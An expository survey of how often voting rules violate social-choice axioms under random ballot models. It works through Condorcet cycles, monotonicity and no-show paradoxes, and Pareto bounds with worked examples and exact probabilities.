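# How often voting rules satisfy their axioms when ballots are random

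## Rankings, axioms and models of random ballots

A voting rule is a procedure that takes voters' rankings of some alternatives and returns a winner. Social choice theory compares voting rules mainly through axioms, which state what a decent rule should do. For instance, one axiom says that a rule should never elect an alternative if every voter ranks the same other alternative above it. By convention, a rule satisfies an axiom only if the axiom holds for every possible list of ballots, so it violates the axiom if it fails on even one list, however odd.

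The strict convention discards information. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) points out that some rules fail an axiom on a large share of the possible ballots and others only on contrived ones, yet both are counted as failing it. An obvious remedy is to put a probability distribution on the ballots and calculate how often the axiom fails.

Several famous theorems show that no voting rule can pass every test. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no method of combining voters' rankings into one collective ranking can respect every unanimous preference, order any two alternatives solely by how voters order those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule under which at least three alternatives can win is either a dictatorship or open to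 manipulation. A rule is open to manipulation if, for some list of ballots, a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012, *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*). Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives and enough voters, no rule with a single winner can both elect every alternative that beats all others head to head and guarantee that no voter does better by staying at home.

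Each theorem proves that a bad list of ballots exists but doesn't show how often such lists occur. In *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, Xia (2021) points out that someone who wants both of Moulin's properties has to choose between rules like Copeland's, which has only the first, and rules like plurality, which has only the second, and that a pass-or-fail table doesn't help them choose. Xia grants that worst-case reasoning may suit high-stakes political elections, but considers it too coarse for frequent, low-stakes uses such as recommender systems and business decisions.

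### Profiles, histograms and majorities

Suppose n voters each rank m alternatives from best to worst, without ties. There are m! possible rankings. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings in one election. Take nine voters and three alternatives, and write ABC for the ranking that puts A first, B second and C last:

- 4 voters: ABC
- 3 voters: CBA
- 2 voters: BCA

The histogram of a profile is the vector with m! entries that counts how many voters cast each ranking. Here it has six entries, three of them zero. It omits only who cast which ranking, so it determines the outcome under any rule that treats all voters alike.

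The majority margin of one alternative over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In the example, B has a margin of 1 over A (5 to 4) and of 3 over C (6 to 3), and C has a margin of 1 over A. An alternative with a positive margin over every other, as B has here, is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the 1780s.

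A profile can lack a Condorcet winner. If three voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever alternative wins, a majority prefers another. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) describes how to handle such majority cycles as a central problem of voting theory.

### Eight rules and their common geometry

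The rules below recur throughout the literature. The last column gives the winner in the nine-voter example.

| Rule | How it finds the winner | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | A |
| Borda | m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, down to 0 for a last; most points | B |
| Veto | Fewest last places | B |
| Instant runoff, or single transferable vote (STV) | Drop the alternative with the fewest first places, recount without it, repeat until one remains | C |
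| Copeland | One point for each rival beaten head to head, commonly half a point for a tie; most points | B |
| Maximin | Compare the alternatives by their worst head-to-head result; the best of these worst results wins | B |
| Ranked pairs | Go through the head-to-head victories from largest to smallest, keeping each unless it closes a cycle with those already kept; the alternative with no kept defeat wins | B |
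| Schulze | A chain of head-to-head results is as strong as its weakest link; the winner has, against every rival, a chain at least as strong as the rival's best chain back | B |

The nine ballots yield three different winners. Plurality elects A with four first places, although five voters rank A last. Instant runoff eliminates B, which has only two first places. Those two ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The last four rules in the table elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Borda and veto also elect it here, but are not guaranteed to in general. All eight rules need a provision for ties.

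The procedures look different but share a geometric form. The histogram, divided by n, is a point in space. Under plurality with three alternatives, the outcome depends on comparisons such as whether the ballots ABC and ACB together outnumber BAC and BCA together. The points where the two sides are equal form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in a plane. Three such comparisons determine the plurality winner. Mossel and colleagues define a hyperplane rule as one for which finitely many hyperplanes divide the space into regions, with the same winner throughout each region. With ℓ hyperplanes there are at most 3^ℓ regions, because a point can lie on either side of each hyperplane or on it. They proved that these are the same rules that Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer had earlier called generalized scoring rules.

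Nearly every familiar rule, including all eight above, is a hyperplane rule. Mossel and colleagues name one exception, Dodgson's rule, which elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives in the voters' rankings to become the Condorcet winner. Replacing each voter with the same number of identical copies can change Dodgson's outcome, but it cannot change the outcome of a hyperplane rule, because the share of voters with each ranking stays the same. A few altered ballots can change a hyperplane rule's winner only when the histogram is already close to one of the hyperplanes.

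### What it means for an axiom to hold at one profile

Measuring how often an axiom holds requires checking it at each profile separately. Xia models an axiom as a function X(r, P) that equals 1 if rule r satisfies the axiom at profile P and 0 otherwise. A rule satisfies the axiom in the classical sense if X(r, P) = 1 for every profile P. When profiles are drawn from a given distribution, the violation rate is the probability that X(r, P) = 0.

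Some axioms can be checked using only the profile P and its winner. Pareto efficiency fails at P if there is another alternative that every voter prefers to the winner. The Condorcet criterion fails at P if P has a Condorcet winner and the rule does not elect it. At the nine-voter profile, all eight rules score 1 on Pareto efficiency. Plurality and instant runoff score 0 on the Condorcet criterion, and the other six rules score 1.

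A profile without a Condorcet winner scores 1 whatever the rule does. The violation rate is therefore a different quantity from the older "Condorcet efficiency", the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet winner, given that one exists. A model that generates many cycles can lower a rule's violation rate because fewer profiles have a Condorcet winner that the rule could fail to elect.

Other axioms compare a rule's outcomes at several profiles. Following William Thomson, Bardier (2025) calls these axioms "relational" and those that concern a single profile "punctual" in *The probability of satisfying axioms*. To decide whether a rule satisfies a relational axiom at a profile P, Xia takes P as the voters' true preferences and considers every profile that the axiom links to P.

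Participation compares P with the n profiles that arise when one voter abstains. It holds at P if no voter prefers the result of their own absence; a failure is called a no-show paradox. Instant runoff violates participation in the classical sense but satisfies it at the nine-voter profile. If an ABC voter abstains, C still wins, now by 5 to 3. If a BCA voter abstains, A and C tie in the final count, and that voter prefers neither to C. The CBA voters cannot gain by abstaining because their favourite, C, already wins.

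Strategy-proofness links P to the profiles in which one voter replaces their true ranking with any of the other m! − 1. Coalitional manipulation extends this to several voters who misreport together and all prefer the new winner. The nine-voter profile can be manipulated this way under instant runoff. If two of the four ABC voters report BAC, the first places become 2 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. A is eliminated, B beats C by 6 to 3, and both misreporting voters get their second choice instead of their last.

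Monotonicity requires that moving the current winner up on ballots never makes it lose. Whether a rule satisfies this at a single profile can be defined in more than one way. Xia gives two versions, one in which a single voter raises the winner and one in which any number of voters do. A rule satisfies the one-voter version at every profile exactly when it satisfies the many-voter version at every profile, so the distinction doesn't matter in the classical theory. But the violation rates can differ. Any profile that fails the one-voter version also fails the many-voter version, while the converse need not hold, so the many-voter violation rate is at least as high.

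Bardier treats relational axioms in yet another way. He assigns probabilities to tuples of profiles, and counts a tuple as satisfying the axiom if its profiles are not connected in a way that matters to the axiom. A degree of satisfaction computed this way is not on the same scale as one computed per profile. Xia found no way to score non-dictatorship at a single profile, because a voter whose favourite wins there is not a dictator if that favourite would lose on other ballots.

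### Where random ballots come from

A violation rate depends on the distribution over profiles as much as on the rule. Five models carry most of the results.

Under **Impartial Culture (IC)**, each voter independently draws one of the m! rankings with equal probability, so all (m!)ⁿ profiles are equally probable. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) traces its first use to Guilbaud's 1952 work on Condorcet's paradox.

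**Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC)**, from the 1970s, instead makes every histogram equally probable. Voters are then no longer independent, as an equivalent urn model shows. The urn starts with one slip for each ranking. Each voter in turn draws a slip, copies it as a ballot, and returns it with one extra slip of the same kind, so each ballot makes the same ballot slightly more probable for the next voter. Without the extra slips, the model is IC.

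**The Mallows model** starts from a central ranking. The probability of any ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of alternatives on which it disagrees with the central ranking and φ is a number between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the model is the same as IC. When φ is below 1, rankings closer to the central one are more probable, and as φ approaches 0 all voters converge on the central ranking.

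**Perturbed Culture** also favours one ranking, but it treats all the others alike, however close they are to it. Each voter takes the reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws uniformly from all m! rankings, so the reference has probability θ + (1 − θ)/m! and every other ranking has probability (1 − θ)/m!. According to *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025), Williamson and Sargent introduced the model in 1967 and Gehrlein later named it. The model tends to IC as θ goes to 0. But as *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) recounts, for any fixed θ above 0 the probability that no Condorcet winner exists vanishes as the electorate grows, whereas under IC it tends to a positive value.

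**The semi-random model**, which Xia first called "smoothed", avoids committing to one distribution. It specifies a set Π of distributions over rankings. An adversary assigns each voter a distribution from Π, with full freedom to coordinate the assignments, and then the votes are drawn independently. The model's figure for an axiom X under a rule r is the lowest probability of satisfaction that the adversary can bring about:

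inf over (π₁, …, πₙ) in Πⁿ of Pr[X(r, P) = 1].

The adversary is a way of modelling the worst case, and *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) calls it "virtual". The paper also notes that IC is the special case in which Π contains only the uniform distribution. Xia's results also require every distribution in Π to give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability. Without that condition, the adversary could choose the exact ballots, and the analysis would reduce to the classical worst case. Flanigan and colleagues use a slightly narrower version, in which the adversary fixes a starting profile and the same form of noise is then applied to each ranking in it.

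The usual criticism of IC is that it resembles no real electorate. Real voters share information, parties and interests, so their rankings are correlated, whereas under IC no ranking is more popular than any other except by chance. Boehmer and colleagues call the model "highly unrealistic". They also found it in 54.6 percent of the papers with experiments on ranked ballots that they collected from three large artificial intelligence conferences, and 16.2 percent used no other model. Because IC has no parameters, every experiment with it uses the same distribution, and Boehmer and colleagues accept it as a common yardstick while urging authors to add other models. Mossel and colleagues defend its use in studying how hard it is to compute a manipulation. They argue that if manipulation is easy under uniform ballots, any proof that it is hard on average must rely on an unnatural assumption that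 excludes uniform ballots.

### Three voters and three alternatives

The smallest interesting case, three voters ranking A, B and C, shows how much the choice of model matters. It has 6³ = 216 profiles, and we want to know how many contain a majority cycle.

Consider the cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single ranking agrees with all three of these preferences, so each voter supports at most two. Each preference needs at least two supporters, which makes six in all, and three voters can supply six only if each supports exactly two. The rankings that do so are ABC, BCA and CAB, and the three majorities come out right only if each appears once. The three rankings can fall to the three voters in six ways. The opposite cycle arises in the same manner from ACB, BAC and CBA. These are all the cyclic profiles, with the ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 in order:

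| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | A beats C, C beats B, B beats A |
|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | ACB, BAC, CBA |
| ABC, CAB, BCA | ACB, CBA, BAC |
| BCA, ABC, CAB | BAC, ACB, CBA |
| BCA, CAB, ABC | BAC, CBA, ACB |
| CAB, ABC, BCA | CBA, ACB, BAC |
| CAB, BCA, ABC | CBA, BAC, ACB |

Under IC each profile has probability 1/216, so a cycle has probability 12/216 = 1/18, about 5.6 percent.

Under IAC, the histograms are equally likely instead of the profiles. Of the 56 histograms, 6 have all three voters agreeing, 30 have exactly two agreeing, and 20 have all three differing. The table's two columns are one histogram each, so the probability is 2/56 = 1/28, or about 3.6 percent. The urn gives the same probability. It produces three different rankings in a given order with probability 1/6 × 1/7 × 1/8 = 1/336, and the two histograms cover twelve such profiles, for a total of 12/336 = 1/28.

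The probability of a cycle differs between IC and IAC only because the models differ in how often all three ballots are different. When they are, the probability of a cycle is one in ten under either model (12 of 120 profiles under IC, 2 of 20 histograms under IAC). But the probability that all three ballots differ is 120/216, about 56 percent, under IC and 20/56, about 36 percent, under IAC.

The other models widen the range of answers. The same count gives (1 − θ)²(1 + 2θ)/18 for Perturbed Culture and 6φ⁴(1 + φ)/Z³ for Mallows, where Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²). For the semi-random model, let Π contain six distributions, one Perturbed Culture with θ = 1/2 around each ranking. An adversary who wants a cycle assigns the three voters the distributions around ABC, BCA and CAB.

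| Model | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| Perturbed Culture, θ = 1/2 | 1/36 ≈ 2.8% |
| Mallows, φ = 1/2 | ≈ 3.1% |
| IAC | 1/28 ≈ 3.6% |
| IC | 1/18 ≈ 5.6% |
| Semi-random, worst case for the Π above | 31/144 ≈ 21.5% |

The first and last rows use the same amount of noise per voter. They differ only in whether the voters scatter around one ranking or around three that form a cycle.

The last row shows that IC gives no upper bound on how often paradoxes occur, although theorists often defend it as a pessimistic benchmark on the grounds that a paradox rare under IC should be rarer still among real voters. Cycles can exceed their IC rate even without an adversary. If each of three voters independently picks one of ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, a cycle has probability 6/27, or 22 percent. Inferring that a paradox is rare in practice because it is rare under IC therefore requires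 assuming that real electorates lean more towards a shared ranking than towards a cyclic split. For cycles the assumption looks sound, since Durand notes that Condorcet winners are extremely frequent in real-world data. For other axioms it would need separate evidence.

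## Exact probabilities from counting profiles and measuring volumes

With three alternatives, listing every profile is feasible for three voters but not for thirty, who have 6³⁰ possible profiles. Exact probabilities can still be found under IC and IAC. Geometry gives the limiting probabilities for large electorates under both, and under IAC systematic counting also gives the probabilities for any number of voters.

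### The Condorcet winner with three alternatives

Each voter adds +1 to A's majority margin over B by ranking A above B and −1 otherwise, and likewise for A's margin over C. The two contributions are equal when the voter ranks A first or last and opposite when A is in the middle. Under IC, each position has probability 1/3, so the average product of the contributions is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is the correlation between the two margins. As the number of voters n grows, the margins divided by √n approach a pair of normal variables with that correlation.

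A is the Condorcet winner if both margins are positive. A linear change of coordinates turns the correlated pair into an independent one, whose distribution looks the same in every direction. The same change opens the quadrant of positive margins from 90 degrees to a wedge of 90° + arcsin(1/3), or about 109.5°. The probability is the wedge's share of the full circle:

Pr[A beats B and C] → 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

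Two alternatives cannot both be Condorcet winners, so the probability that one exists is the sum of the probabilities for A, B and C. For large IC electorates, this sum approaches 3/4 + (3/2π)·arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.912, a limit that goes back to Guilbaud's 1952 work. About 8.8 percent of profiles therefore have no Condorcet winner in a large electorate, compared with 5.6 percent with three voters and 8.7 percent with 101.

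For IAC, William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn found in 1976 a formula that holds for every odd n:

Pr[a Condorcet winner exists] = 15(n + 3)² / (16(n + 2)(n + 4)).

At n = 3 the formula gives 540/560 = 27/28, which leaves 1/28 for the cycles, matching the enumeration above. Since (n + 2)(n + 4) = (n + 3)² − 1, the formula quickly approaches its limit of 15/16, or 93.75 percent. With 25 voters, the probability is only about 0.1 percentage points above that limit.

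The limit also follows from a short volume calculation. For a large electorate, IAC makes the shares of the six rankings a uniformly random point among all sextuples of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Let u be the share of voters who put A first, v the share who put A last, and b the share with the ranking BAC. A beats B if v + b < 1/2, and A loses to C if u + b < 1/2. The density of (u, v, b) is 120uv, where the factors u and v appear because each of these groups pools two rankings. The probability that A beats B and loses to C is therefore

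∫ from 0 to 1/2 of 120 · [(1/2 − b)²/2]² db = ∫ from 0 to 1/2 of 30(1/2 − b)⁴ db = 3/16.

A beats B and loses to C with probability 3/16, and beats C and loses to B with the same probability. The remaining 5/8 is split equally between beating both rivals and losing to both, because reversing every ballot swaps the two events. So A is the Condorcet winner with probability 5/16. The same holds for B and C, and at most one candidate can be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that one exists is 15/16.

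### Counting integer points

Most violation rates under IAC can be calculated the same way. All histograms are equally probable, so the violation rate is the number of histograms at which the rule fails the axiom, divided by the total number of histograms with n voters. For three alternatives, the denominator is the binomial coefficient C(n + 5, 5). The numerator is harder to find, but for a hyperplane rule the failing histograms are usually those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, such as "A has more first places than B" and "more voters prefer B to A than A to B". These inequalities define a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the failing histograms are the points with whole-number coordinates inside it. Adding voters enlarges the polytope without changing its shape.

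Eugène Ehrhart proved in 1962 that the number of integer points in a polytope enlarged n times is a quasi-polynomial in n. A quasi-polynomial is a list of q polynomials, where the remainder of n divided by q determines which one applies, and q is called the period. For example, n voters choosing between alternatives A and B can produce n + 1 histograms. Alternative A has a strict majority in n/2 of them if n is even and in (n + 1)/2 if n is odd, so the count is a quasi-polynomial with period 2. As n grows, the points fill the polytope more evenly, and the violation rate tends to the polytope's share of the volume of the whole space of histograms.

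Voting theorists took a while to find this theorem. According to Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Huang and Chua reinvented parts of it in 2000, and two groups independently connected Ehrhart's original work to voting in 2007 and 2008. Before that, people summed over the inequalities by hand. Schürmann (2011), in *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*, reduced the work by pooling rankings that enter all the inequalities in the same way into one weighted variable, as u and v each pooled two rankings in the integral above.

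Bruns and Ichim (2021), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, show that for any voting rule, if strict inequalities without constant terms describe an event, and at least one profile satisfies them, the event keeps a positive probability under IAC however large the electorate. The nine-voter profile in the previous section, where there are no ties and plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner B, is therefore enough to prove that plurality's violation rate for the Condorcet criterion does not shrink to zero as the electorate grows, but the rate itself still has to be calculated.

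### Missing the Condorcet winner and electing the Condorcet loser

Bruns and Ichim give limits under IAC for three, four and five alternatives. A Condorcet winner exists with probability 93.8 percent for three alternatives, 83.8 percent for four and 75.3 percent for five. Each cell in the table below gives the Condorcet efficiency, then the violation rate, which is one minus the efficiency, multiplied by the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. "Runoff" means a second round between the top two alternatives, which is the same as instant runoff when there are three alternatives.

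| Rule | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 88.1% / 11.1% | 74.3% / 21.6% | 61.4% / 29.0% |
| Plurality with runoff | 96.9% / 3.0% | 91.2% / 7.4% | 83.2% / 12.6% |
| Veto | 63.0% / 34.7% | 55.2% / 37.6% | 50.9% / 37.0% |
| Borda | 91.1% / 8.3% | 87.1% / 10.8% | 85.4% / 11.0% |

Plurality gets worse quickly as the number of alternatives grows, while Borda barely changes. With five alternatives, plurality fails the Condorcet criterion on more than a quarter of all histograms. Adding a runoff between Borda's top two raises its efficiency to 100, 99.6 and 99.1 percent for three, four and five alternatives. Veto's efficiency drops from four alternatives to five, but its violation rate also drops because fewer histograms have a Condorcet winner.

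A worse mistake is to elect the Condorcet loser, the alternative that loses to every other alternative head to head. When a Condorcet loser exists, plurality elects it in 3.0 percent of cases with three alternatives, 2.3 percent with four and 1.8 percent with five.

Condorcet extensions are rules that always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. When there is none, some of them can elect a Condorcet loser. Maximin is one of these, and textbooks include this as an objection to it. With four alternatives, about 8 percent of histograms in the limit have a Condorcet loser but no Condorcet winner, so no Condorcet extension can have a higher limiting failure rate. Brandt and colleagues calculated maximin's exact rate, which peaks at 2.2 percent with three voters and tends to about 0.06 percent as the number of voters grows. Maximin thus elects the Condorcet loser in only a small fraction of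 the cases where it could, and the objection seems merely formal under IAC.

### Monotonicity failures in runoffs

Under runoff rules, raising the winner on some ballots can make it lose. For example, suppose that of 17 voters, 6 rank the candidates ABC, 5 CAB, 4 BCA and 2 BAC. Under instant runoff, C drops out with 5 first places and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters move A to the top, B drops out instead, with 4 first places, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

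*The likelihood of monotonicity paradoxes in run-off elections* (Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg, 1996) gives the exact condition under which this can happen with three alternatives, leaving ties aside. A majority must prefer some rival to the winner, and that rival must hold more than a quarter of the first places. The rival needs the majority to win the new final. To reach that final, it must overtake the third alternative in first places. Its majority in the final consists of its own first-place voters and some of the third alternative's smaller group, so its own voters must make up more than half of that majority, and therefore more than a quarter of all voters. In the example, C has 5 of 17 first places and 9 of 17 voters prefer it to A. The nine-voter profile in the previous section just misses the condition because B has only 2 of the 9 first places, although a majority prefers it to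 the instant-runoff winner C.

Lepelley and colleagues turned the condition into inequalities and summed over them. For n = 24, 36, 48 and so on, the proportion of histograms with such a failure is

n(26n⁴ − 325n³ − 760n² + 9360n + 19584) / (576(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5)).

This probability is 1.2 percent with 24 voters and 3.4 percent with 96, and it tends to 13/288, about 4.5 percent, as the number of voters grows. They also counted the reverse case, in which a loser wins after some voters lower it in their rankings. They compared these results with those for Coombs' rule, which drops the alternative with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places.

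| Limit under IAC, three alternatives | Instant runoff | Coombs |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the winner makes it lose | 13/288 ≈ 4.5% | 1/18 ≈ 5.6% |
| Lowering a loser makes it win | 17/864 ≈ 2.0% | 7/108 ≈ 6.5% |
| At least one of the two | 397/6912 ≈ 5.7% | 151/1296 ≈ 11.7% |

Lepelley and colleagues concluded that these failures can hardly be called extremely rare. The figures count every profile where some change of ballots would produce the paradox, even if no voter has a reason to make that change. They also found that under instant runoff, voters who elect a loser by ranking it lower always prefer it to the old winner, so those 2 percent of profiles are also open to manipulation by a coalition. Voters who make a winner lose by ranking it higher sometimes gain from the change and sometimes don't.

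The rates also depend on IAC's even spread over all six rankings. With three alternatives, preferences are single-peaked when nobody ranks one particular alternative last, as may happen with a centrist between two extremes. If all single-peaked histograms are equally probable, the rate of the first failure under instant runoff falls to 5/288, or 1.7 percent, and the second failure disappears. Under Coombs' rule, the first failure disappears and the rate of the second falls to 4.6 percent.

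All these figures allow any number of voters to change their ballots. If only one voter may do so, the outcome can change only at a near-tie, and near-ties become rare as the electorate grows. Under IAC, the monotonicity violation rate therefore tends to zero when only one voter may change their ballot, compared with 4.5 percent when any number may.

### No-show paradoxes, by groups and by single voters

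Participation can likewise hold for every single voter but fail for a group. Doubling the nine-voter profile gives 8 voters who rank ABC, 6 who rank CBA and 4 who rank BCA. Instant runoff still eliminates B and elects C, by 10 to 8, and no single voter gains by staying at home. But if five of the ABC voters stay at home, the first-place counts are 3 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. A is eliminated and B beats C by 7 to 6, so the five get their second choice instead of their last.

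*Scoring run-off paradoxes for variable electorates* (Lepelley and Merlin, 2001) estimates how often a voter or a group can profit from abstaining under runoff rules with three alternatives, for both IC and IAC. For instant runoff, the large-electorate limit under IAC is again a volume. Suppose B is eliminated and C then beats A. Let a, b and c be the shares of first places, and w the share of voters with the ranking ACB. To put B into the final instead of A, ABC voters with a combined share slightly above a − b must abstain. B then gets b from its own supporters and b − w from the remaining ABC voters, against c + w for C, so the abstention succeeds if 2b > c + 2w. Integrating over this region and adding the six ways of assigning the roles gives 47/1152, or about 4.1 percent. *Scoring Run-off Rules, Single-peaked Preferences and Paradoxes of Variable Electorate* (Kamwa, Merlin and Top, 2018)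 finds that the problem never occurs with single-peaked preferences under runoff rules that always elect the Condorcet winner on such profiles.

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, counted the profiles where one voter acting alone gains by abstaining. Under Copeland's rule, with three alternatives and ties broken alphabetically, a typical case is a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B by a single vote. All three have one victory each, so A wins the tie. If a CBA voter stays away, B and C draw level, B moves half a point ahead of A, and the absentee gets B instead of A. For odd n the number of histograms of this and the related kind is

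n⁴/192 − 5n²/96 + 3/64,

with a slightly different polynomial for even n. At n = 13 this comes to 140 of 8,568 histograms, or 1.63 percent, which is the maximum. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, reaches at most 1.55 percent, at 14 and 16 voters. For maximin, which needs four alternatives before the paradox can occur, the maximum is 0.55 percent at 14 voters.

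After these peaks the rates fall towards zero. The number of histograms on which Copeland fails grows like n⁴/192 and the number of all histograms like n⁵/120, so the violation rate is close to 5/(8n), about 0.06 percent with a thousand voters. The first count grows more slowly by a factor of n because a violation requires one margin to equal exactly 0 or 1, which removes one degree of freedom.

Maximin's figure also shows that the failures implied by Moulin's impossibility theorem can be rare. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, proved by computer that with four alternatives, some Condorcet extension satisfies participation for up to 11 voters, but none does for 12 or more. At 14 voters, maximin fails participation on only about one histogram in 180.

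### Why the method stalls at about four alternatives

The histogram has m! entries that add up to n, so the polytopes have dimension m! − 1. That is 5 for three alternatives, 23 for four, 119 for five and 719 for six. The number of separate polytopes also grows. For single-voter abstention, Copeland's rule with three alternatives needs 4 polytopes and Black's rule needs 12, but maximin with four alternatives needs 168, each with 8 to 10 constraints besides the obvious ones. The resulting quasi-polynomial has a period of 55,440, so it consists of 55,440 different polynomials.

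In *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections*, Bruns, Ichim and Söger (2017) reported computing times for four alternatives of seconds to a few days on a fast machine with 32 parallel threads. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel could not complete the no-show paradox calculation for Black's rule with four alternatives, even with a tailored version of the software and a computing cluster. They expected calculations for five alternatives to remain infeasible for years.

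That is still true of complete quasi-polynomials, but Bruns and Ichim have since computed the limits alone for five alternatives. Their algorithm finds a polytope's volume by adding and subtracting the volumes of simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists took about a minute to compute and is a fraction with a 70-digit denominator. Plurality's Condorcet efficiency required 39 billion simplices, 646 gigabytes of memory and more than five days of preparation before a cluster finished the sum. Each further inequality multiplies the computation required, and their hardware could handle at most eight beyond the sign conditions. Rules such as ranked pairs, whose winner depends on the order of many margins, would need far more. The approach also depends on IAC, since most other models don't make the histograms equally probable.

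### Pareto efficiency

Some axioms need no such machinery. Under IC, each voter ranks a given alternative x below another given alternative y with probability 1/2, so all n voters do so with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A rule can violate Pareto efficiency only at profiles where this happens for some pair. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so no rule whatsoever, not even one designed to choose badly, violates Pareto efficiency with probability above

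m(m − 1) · 2⁻ⁿ.

With 4 alternatives and 30 voters the bound is 12/2³⁰, about one in 89 million.

Some rules in common use do violate the axiom. In sequential majority voting, which many legislatures use for amendments, alternatives face each other in a series of pairwise votes, and the winner of each vote goes on to the next. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives ACDB, CDBA and BACD. A beats C, B beats A, and D beats B, each by two to one. D wins although all three voters prefer C to D. A pass-or-fail table therefore lists the procedure as inefficient, but under IC with 30 voters it almost never elects an alternative that every voter ranks below some other one.

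How fast the bound shrinks depends heavily on the model. Under IAC, all voters rank x below y if the histogram uses only the half of the rankings that place x below y. For 4 alternatives and 30 voters, multiplying the share of such histograms by the 12 ordered pairs gives a bound of about one in 16,000, more than five thousand times the figure for IC. The bound is larger under IAC because the urn tends to produce voters who resemble each other, and a Pareto violation requires unanimity.

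With few voters and many alternatives the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, and for good reason. Take two voters under IC and go down the first voter's ranking. The alternative in position k escapes being ranked lower than some other by both voters only if the second voter puts it above all k − 1 alternatives before it, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of undominated alternatives is therefore

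1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

With two voters and m = 100 alternatives, the expected number of Pareto-efficient alternatives is about 5.2, so a rule that ignored the ballots and drew a winner at random would violate Pareto efficiency about 95 percent of the time. Adding a third voter raises the expected number to about 14 of the 100.

### The fading Condorcet winner

Robert May proved in 1971 that under IC, for any fixed number of voters n ≥ 3, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as the number of alternatives m grows. In 2022 Lisa Sauermann showed that for odd n, this probability falls at the rate m^(−(n − 1)/(n + 1)).

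A rough argument for three voters shows where the exponent comes from. IC is equivalent to each voter giving each alternative an independent, uniformly random score between 0 and 1. Suppose an alternative falls short of a perfect score by about d with each voter. A rival then has probability d of scoring higher with any one voter, and about 3d² of scoring higher with at least two, which is enough to beat it. For the alternative to beat all m − 1 rivals, d² must be of order 1/m, so d must be of order m^(−1/2). All three shortfalls are that small with probability of order m^(−3/2). Multiplying by the number of alternatives, m, gives a total probability of order m^(−1/2). Working out the integral gives a constant factor of π^(3/2)/2, about 2.78, so with three voters and 10,000 alternatives a Condorcet winner exists about 2.8 percent of the time.

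*Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a small committee can do well against every outsider when single winners are hard to find. It considers a fixed number of voters and a growing number of alternatives, a setting it connects with recommender systems and with training AI models on human feedback. A committee of k alternatives is α-winning if, for every outsider, at least a fraction α of the voters prefer some member to it. The committee is α-dominating if, for every outsider, at least that fraction prefer the same member to it. For each property, the paper finds a sharp threshold in α, below which such a committee almost surely exists and above which almost surely none does, provided that the fixed number of voters is large enough.

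| Under IC | Threshold for α-winning | Threshold for α-dominating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of alternatives, voters → ∞ | 1 − 1/(k + 1) | 1/2 |
| Fixed number of voters, alternatives → ∞ | 1 − 1/k | 1/2 − 1/(2k) |

In the first row, a voter prefers a given outsider to all k members with probability 1/(k + 1), and with many voters the share who do is close to that. The values in the second row are lower because there are so many outsiders that some suit the electorate unusually well. To reach 1 − 1/k, one can divide the voters into k equal groups and pick for each group an alternative that all its members rank near the top. Some outsider may please one entire group better, but an outsider that also wins over a sizeable part of the other groups is very unlikely to exist, even among so many. A pair can satisfy just under half the voters against any outsider, compared with two thirds when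 there are few alternatives. For a single winner, both thresholds in the second row are zero.

Lin and colleagues also use their result on dominating committees to obtain a worst-case impossibility. For every k and every α above 1/2 − 1/(2k), a random profile usually has no α-dominating committee of size k, so at least one profile has none. For pairs, this lowers the known limit from 1/3 to 1/4. Other researchers have conjectured that every profile has a 1/3-winning pair. Under the new limit, some profiles have no 1/3-dominating pair, so the conjecture cannot be proved by finding one in every profile.

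## How the dimension of a set of profiles determines its probability

Exact counting becomes impractical at about four alternatives and depends on IAC. Often it is enough to know how fast a probability shrinks as the electorate grows, and a theorem by Lirong Xia gives this rate for any fixed number of alternatives. It covers IC, the Mallows model, Perturbed Culture and the semi-random model.

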